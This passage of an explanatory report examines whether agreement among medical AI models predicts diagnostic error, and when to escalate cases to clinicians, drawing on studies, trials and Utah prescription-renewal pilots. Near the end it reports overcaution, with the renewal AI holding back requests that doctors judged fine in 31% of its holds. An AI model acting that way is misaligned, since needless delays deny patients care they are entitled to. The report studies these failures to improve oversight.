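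That is a real reduction in errors, but the 15% limit was easy to meet. Only 13.4% of unanimous MedQA answers are wrong, so releasing all of them would already meet it. ProbeGuard withheld 45% largely because a few hundred held-out questions are too few to prove, under such strict rules, that the error rate is below 15%. When the researchers used 875 unanimous questions to choose the cutoff, the share of unanimous questions it answered rose to 89%. No cutoff met a 10% limit until they added the extra data. ProbeGuard then answered 22% of the unanimous questions, with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

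The limit applies to the average error rate over all unanimous questions, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of patient. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 4.0% in endocrinology. Both figures are imprecise because they come from about 50 questions or fewer, but they show how a cutoff can meet the limit overall and not in every specialty. A hospital could set a separate cutoff for each specialty if it had enough confirmed cases in each.

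The guarantee also holds only if new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. A cutoff chosen on MedQA would guarantee nothing on questions like those in MedXpertQA, where four in five unanimous answers are wrong. Even the modest difference between MedQA and MMLU-Pro was enough that no cutoff passed when Wang and colleagues pooled the two. A hospital would need several hundred of its own cases with confirmed diagnoses, and would have to repeat the procedure whenever its mix of patients changed or it replaced the base model.

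### Other ways to challenge agreement

ProbeGuard's search is not very independent of the answer it challenges, because the same model writes both the answer and the search queries. If the model doesn't think of a disease, it may not search for it either. *Rethinking LLM Verification*, by Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, describes a check against a medical ontology, an outside catalogue of medical concepts and the links between them. But the system consults the ontology only when the model abstains, so confident wrong answers are never checked against it. A hospital could instead have a second model write the queries from the patient's notes, without giving it the first model's answer, though none of these studies tests that.

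A second model can also assess the answer directly. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected errors well when they varied between samples, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but poorly when they repeated in every sample, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. They then had another model read each answer and trained a small classifier on that model's internal activations to predict whether the answer was right. Combining this classifier with a similar one on the original model raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong, and access to both models' internal activations, which most commercial models don't provide.

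For multiple-choice questions, a tester can reorder the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. According to Althoubi, accuracy in Ding's reordering test fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement depended on an option's position in the list. Reordering is useful for checking benchmark results, but a doctor's open question has no options to reorder.

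Changing the patient's details works for open questions too. If the notes mention recent surgery, which raises the risk of a blood clot, deleting that detail should make a model less confident in pulmonary embolism. If its confidence doesn't change, the diagnosis may be based on a general pattern of breathlessness and chest pain.

Models often keep a diagnosis when the findings change enough to make it wrong. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of synthetic cases in which a few altered findings change the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 got 54% of the original cases right. In 52% of those pairs, it gave the old diagnosis for the altered case too, and it found the new one in only 29%. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the most errors of this kind. A panel didn't solve the problem. With Qwen3-32B as the base model, the MDAgents panel kept the old diagnosis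 in 40% of the pairs whose original case it had solved, compared with 43% for the model alone, and it solved fewer original cases.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel in which each specialist model edits a finding in the case notes, for example by removing or reversing it. The system measures how far the edit shifts the probability of the diagnosis, and the specialists use these shifts as arguments in their discussion. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B on only 30 published case reports, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3% when the researchers removed the editing step. They didn't test whether a small shift predicts a wrong answer, which a warning system would need.

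The choice of edit also matters. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that should alter its answer, then answer again. When it doubled one patient's weight, its dose of a blood thinner correctly doubled. In another case, about a young man with diarrhoea, the model changed only the patient's sex, and its answer stayed the same. A program that counted this as a robust diagnosis would be wrong, because the edit did not test the diagnosis.

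## When to send a case to a clinician, and what the clinician does

Whether to send a case to a clinician depends on the models' votes, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much clinician time a check would take.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a panel's answer has a probability p of being wrong, and that a wrong answer does harm H if it reaches the patient. Without a review, the expected harm is p × H. A clinician who reviews the case catches a wrong answer with probability r, which lowers the expected harm to p × H × (1 − r), but the review has a cost, C. The review saves p × H × r, so the hospital should escalate the case when

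p × H × r > C

or, written as a threshold for the chance of error, when

p > C ÷ (H × r)

Harm and cost need to be measured in the same unit, and the cost of one ordinary review is a convenient choice. C, the cost of a review, should include more than the clinician's time, because a review can also lead to an unnecessary scan or cause a doctor to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, a panel diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Its members disagree on 250 cases, which contain 60 of the errors. The hospital sends those 250 cases to reviewers, who catch 80% of the 60 errors.

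| | Members disagree | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 250 | 750 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 |
| Error rate | 24% | 5.3% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 48 | 0 |
| Errors that reach patients | 12 | 40 |

With review, 52 errors reach patients, compared with 100 without it. If the hospital had picked 250 cases at random, reviewers would have seen about 25 errors and caught 20, so the signal accounts for 28 of the 48 errors caught. Perfect reviewers would catch only 12 more, because the other 40 errors are in cases that are not sent to them.

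Reviewing the 250 split cases catches about one error per 5 reviews. Reviewing the other 750 would catch another 32 errors, or about one per 23 reviews. A hospital willing to do ten reviews to prevent one error should therefore review only the split cases. A hospital willing to do thirty should review every case, so the disagreement signal would not reduce its number of reviews.

### Staffing and dangerous diagnoses

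The threshold depends on the burden of a review and the harm of an error. In the next table, a daytime review has a burden of 1 unit, and a night review has a burden of 3 because the only doctor on duty has to leave other patients. Reviewers catch 80% of errors throughout, and the harm figures are invented.

| Case | Harm of an error | Review cost | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
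| Ordinary diagnosis, day | 10 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Ordinary diagnosis, night | 10 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Possible missed embolism, day | 200 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Possible missed embolism, night | 200 | 3 | 1.9% |

At night, an ordinary split case with a 24% chance of error no longer justifies a review, but a possible embolism still does at 2%. Short staffing can also make reviewers less careful. If they caught half of the errors instead of 80%, 70 errors would reach patients in the 1,000-case example, even with the same number of cases reviewed.

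One dissenting vote can therefore be enough to escalate a case. Suppose that four of five models diagnose pneumonia in the patient with breathlessness and chest pain, and the fifth diagnoses pulmonary embolism. If past records show that embolism is the right answer in 3% of such splits, a daytime review is worth 0.03 × 200 × 0.8, or 4.8 times its cost. If the fifth model had suggested bronchitis, with the same 3% chance of being right but a harm of only 5, the review would be worth 0.12 times its cost. A program that only counts votes would treat both cases the same way, because each is a four-to-one split.

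The 3% has to come from real records, because a model that names embolism for every breathless patient would also produce four-to-one splits, and its vote would add no information. The chance of embolism might be above 0.6% even when all the models vote for pneumonia. In that case, a doctor should look for a clot however the models vote.

A hospital would have to estimate these chances from its own confirmed cases, separately for each patient group, because models agree more often about some groups than others. A certified cutoff like ProbeGuard's doesn't replace this step, since it limits how often released answers are wrong but treats every error as equally bad.

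### Asking more models first

Escalation can also happen in stages, first to more models and then to a clinician. Asking more models takes seconds and costs cents, so by the same rule a much smaller chance of error justifies it. But additional models catch fewer errors than a clinician might, because they share some of the first model's mistakes.

In *ConfAgents*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o alone answered MedQA exam questions in 2.1 seconds, while the panels ColaCare and MedAgents took 98 and 113 seconds, about 50 times as long. The panels were also 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate. The researchers argue that most of this benefit comes from a small share of difficult questions, so they built a system that consults a panel only for those.

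ConfAgents finds the difficult questions with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers. A single model first gives each option a probability. The system then checks how much probability the model gave the right option on similar questions with known answers, and sets a minimum that the right option reached in about 95% of them. Every option that reaches this minimum on the new question goes into the set.

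Suppose a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included in the set. If the model gives embolism 0.85, pneumonia 0.10 and heart failure 0.05, the set contains only embolism, and the system answers immediately. If the probabilities are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, the set contains both embolism and pneumonia, so the system recruits specialist models in the relevant fields. Each specialist searches a medical manual and writes a report, then the first model reads the reports and decides.

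The table gives the results on MedQA with DeepSeek-V3 as the base model.

| Questions sent to the panel | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 7 |
| Chosen by a simple confidence cutoff | 67.8% | 110 |
| Chosen by conformal prediction | 75.7% | 66 |
| All | 76.5% | 193 |

Conformal prediction cut the time by two-thirds and lowered accuracy by less than a point, a difference that could be due to chance. The timings suggest that about a third of the questions went to the panel. The simple cutoff took longer and gained little, so it seems to have sent the panel the wrong questions.

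Some of the panel's advantage may come from a weak baseline. With GPT-4o, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the single model's accuracy from 56.8% to 72.4% without making it slower. ConfAgents reached 80.2% in about 9 seconds.

The 95% figure means that the set should contain the right answer for about 95% of all questions, not that 95% of the answers released without a panel are right. The usual proof also assumes that the earlier questions and the new one are drawn in the same way from the same population, whereas ConfAgents picks the earlier questions most similar to each new one.

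ConfAgents doesn't recheck confident answers, even when they are wrong, just as MDAgents never sends a case it rates as simple to a panel. ConfAgents doesn't send any cases to a person either, though Zhao and colleagues name that as a next step.

### One flag is enough

The lead researcher behind MDAgents later worked on *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which arranges models in three tiers loosely modelled on nurses, physicians and senior specialists. Each model rates the risk of a case from low to critical, then gives its confidence in that rating, its reasons and a yes-or-no answer on whether the case should go up a tier. One "yes" is enough to escalate the case, whatever the other models answer.

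The higher tier can refuse the case and return it with comments. It accepted 85% of cases from the first tier and 70% of those from the second, so it could still reject a lone warning. A final model reads all the opinions and gives an assessment, and the system can request human review.

The models requested human review more often when their confidence was high than when it was low. This confidence was in the risk rating, and the highest confidence mostly went with high or critical risk, so there was good reason to request review, although Kim and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive. Under the rule p × H × r > C, danger is a reason to escalate a case, as well as doubt.

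Safety scores fell most when the researchers removed the first tier. Putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. That makes sense, because a case that the first tier wrongly clears never reaches the later ones.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system beat the next-best method by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. These benchmarks test skills such as refusing unethical requests, resisting misleading images and allocating scarce care, so the scores are weak evidence about diagnostic errors.

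In a small study, six doctors gave feedback on 20 triage scenarios, and the system's score rose from 8 right to 12. The doctors averaged 51.8% by themselves. Their feedback corrected four answers and made none worse, but four changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way one time in eight. An answer in this benchmark also counts as correct if it fits a specified ethical principle, such as fairness, so the study didn't test whether doctors can correct a wrong diagnosis. The doctors agreed moderately on whether human review had been necessary, but not at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks.

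### What MEDLEY shows the clinician

A clinician's chance of catching an error depends partly on what the screen shows. Abtahi, the researcher behind MEDLEY, argues in the Karolinska Institutet interview that one confident answer with a polished explanation encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. He wants doctors to see where models differ and a record of what each was trained on. A minority diagnosis from a model trained on patients like the one being diagnosed might then deserve more attention than a single vote would normally get.

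The demonstrator's website, Karolinska Institutet's *MEDLEY*, sorts diagnoses into three groups. A primary diagnosis has at least 30% support, an alternative has 10% to 29%, and a minority diagnosis has less than 10%. With 31 models, a diagnosis with three votes or fewer is in the minority group. The percentages count related models as separate votes, since the list includes both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and several other makers have more than one entry.

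Agreement among the models ranged from around 48% on complex synthetic cases to over 90% on well-established diagnoses. The default screen leaves out minority diagnoses, and the design offers the full range of opinions only when agreement is low. If all the models made the same error, the clinician would therefore see the simplest display. The clinician would also have to click to see a single vote for embolism, unless the designers made an exception for dangerous conditions.

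Clinicians haven't yet tested whether MEDLEY improves their decisions. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) says the demonstrator proves that the approach is technically feasible but doesn't validate its clinical performance. Abtahi calls for studies that compare doctors using MEDLEY with those using a single model and those working unaided, and for research on when several opinions become too many.

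### How doctors respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how much incorrect advice from one model can mislead doctors. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

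| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The loss on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the averages also include doctors who never saw the errors. But the comparison group had correct advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have with no AI.

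Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so the drop may be different in practice.

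Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. A hospital could ask the reviewer to record a diagnosis before seeing the panel's answer. That takes longer, but it gives the hospital an opinion the models haven't influenced.

### Would a "models agree" label make this worse?

These trials didn't test a label that tells the doctor several models agree. Such a label could well increase deference, because people reasonably trust several opinions more than one. The risk depends on how many of the panel's errors are unanimous, as an extension of the invented example shows.

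Suppose doctors read all 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and catch half the errors. The hospital then labels each answer "models agree" or "models disagree". Doctors are more careful with answers labelled "models disagree" and catch 80% of the errors in them, but the "models agree" label reassures them, so they catch fewer of the errors in those answers than before.

If the panel splits on 60 of the 100 errors, doctors catch 48 of them. To match the original 50, they need to catch only 2 of the 40 unanimous errors, so the labels help unless doctors almost stop checking unanimous answers. If the models share most of their mistakes and split on only 20 errors, doctors catch 16 of them and need to catch 34 of the 80 unanimous ones, or about 43%, so even a modest drop from the original 50% catch rate could cancel the benefit. A hospital with a highly correlated panel might do better to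 label only the splits, although some doctors would soon learn to take a missing label as approval.

The closest test of such a display is a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

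This is encouraging evidence that a signal from several models can make doctors more careful. But the same physicians also saw the benchmark figure, so the effect of the traffic light can't be isolated. The light reflected only the average of the three ratings, so it didn't show disagreement. The overall score also doesn't show what doctors did when the light wrongly approved an answer, as a "models agree" label would whenever all the models agreed on a wrong answer.

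### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American company, runs a free online service that uses AI to suggest diagnoses and can pass the patient to one of its doctors. According to Sacra's *Doctronic Multi Agent Consensus Triage*, a summary for investors, several specialist agents discuss the symptoms and must agree before the patient sees a list of up to four diagnoses. Patients therefore don't see any earlier disagreement, and Sacra doesn't report how often the agents initially disagree.

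Doctronic's own study used records from 500 telehealth consultations. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80% of them and that nobody independent had reviewed the paper. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports another company figure, a 99.2% match on treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases. Treatment plans can match when diagnoses don't, since many minor illnesses call for the same treatment. Both figures measure agreement with doctors, so they don't establish whether the doctors were right.

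In Utah, the company's system also renews existing prescriptions, under an agreement in which the state waives some of its laws. The patient proves their identity and answers questions about side effects and changes in health, and the system checks a pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. A request that needs more attention goes to a doctor. The triggers given in these accounts are doubts about the patient's answers or records, and a split vote between models isn't among them.

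Under the original plan, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and the system would then renew that class by itself. Reviewing 250 is enough to expose common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in those 250, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, gives results from the programme's first months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it wanted more information, such as a laboratory test. The doctors considered that caution justified 69% of the time and excessive 31% of the time. For every 1,000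 requests, this works out as follows:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System wanted more information | 193 | 87 |

In the doctors' judgement, 258 of the 1,000 requests should not have been renewed without a doctor's approval. The system held back 193 of these (75%) but would have renewed the other 65. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told AP that the system had been overly cautious. The 87 unnecessary delays support his view, but the 65 disputed renewals show that the system was sometimes not cautious enough.

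The figures are based on the opinions of doctors in the programme on a limited number of cases. They don't show whether any patient came to harm, how serious the disagreements were, or whether patients did better than they would have with an ordinary renewal. Some disputed renewals may have needed only a routine blood test.

Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told AP that the 190 eligible drugs include blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In March 2026, eleven board members asked the state to halt the programme. The state kept it but removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Every request for a removed drug goes to a doctor, however confident the system is.

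### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

A newer Utah pilot reduces physician supervision in stages, a safeguard that diagnostic panels could copy. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels after analysing a scan of the patient's face. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have been sent. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

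Spot checks can reveal errors that no warning signal has flagged, provided the cases are chosen at random. In the 1,000-case example, checking 10% of the unanimous answers would mean reading 75 cases with about 4 errors, of which reviewers would catch about 3. Few patients would be protected directly, but the hospital could learn that its unanimous answers are wrong 5% of the time rather than 1%. Because these checks happen after the event, they suit low-risk decisions, such as prescribing an acne cream, better than cases where a missed embolism could cause serious harm before the review.

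August AI, which renews prescriptions in another Utah pilot, also starts with approval in advance and moves to later review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Independent results may follow, because two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have agreed to test AI tools and report their findings to the state (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

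### Studies in clinics

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, before an urgent care visit. Primary care physicians then rated the effect of the conversation. Of 44 ratings, 30 were harmless or somewhat harmless, 13 were neutral, and one was somewhat harmful. In 25 cases, the physician thought the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did in the consultation. AMIE is built on one language model, so the study doesn't provide evidence about panels. But because AMIE's advice often influenced the consultation, wrong advice matters even when a doctor makes the final decision.

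The planned evaluation of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess will add a panel to the systems researchers have tried with patients. But MAI-DxO's roles don't vote, so comparing its recommendations with the doctors' won't show whether disagreement predicts error. To find out, the researchers would have to either run the system several times on each patient's case or add models from other makers, and record the first answers before anyone knew the diagnosis.
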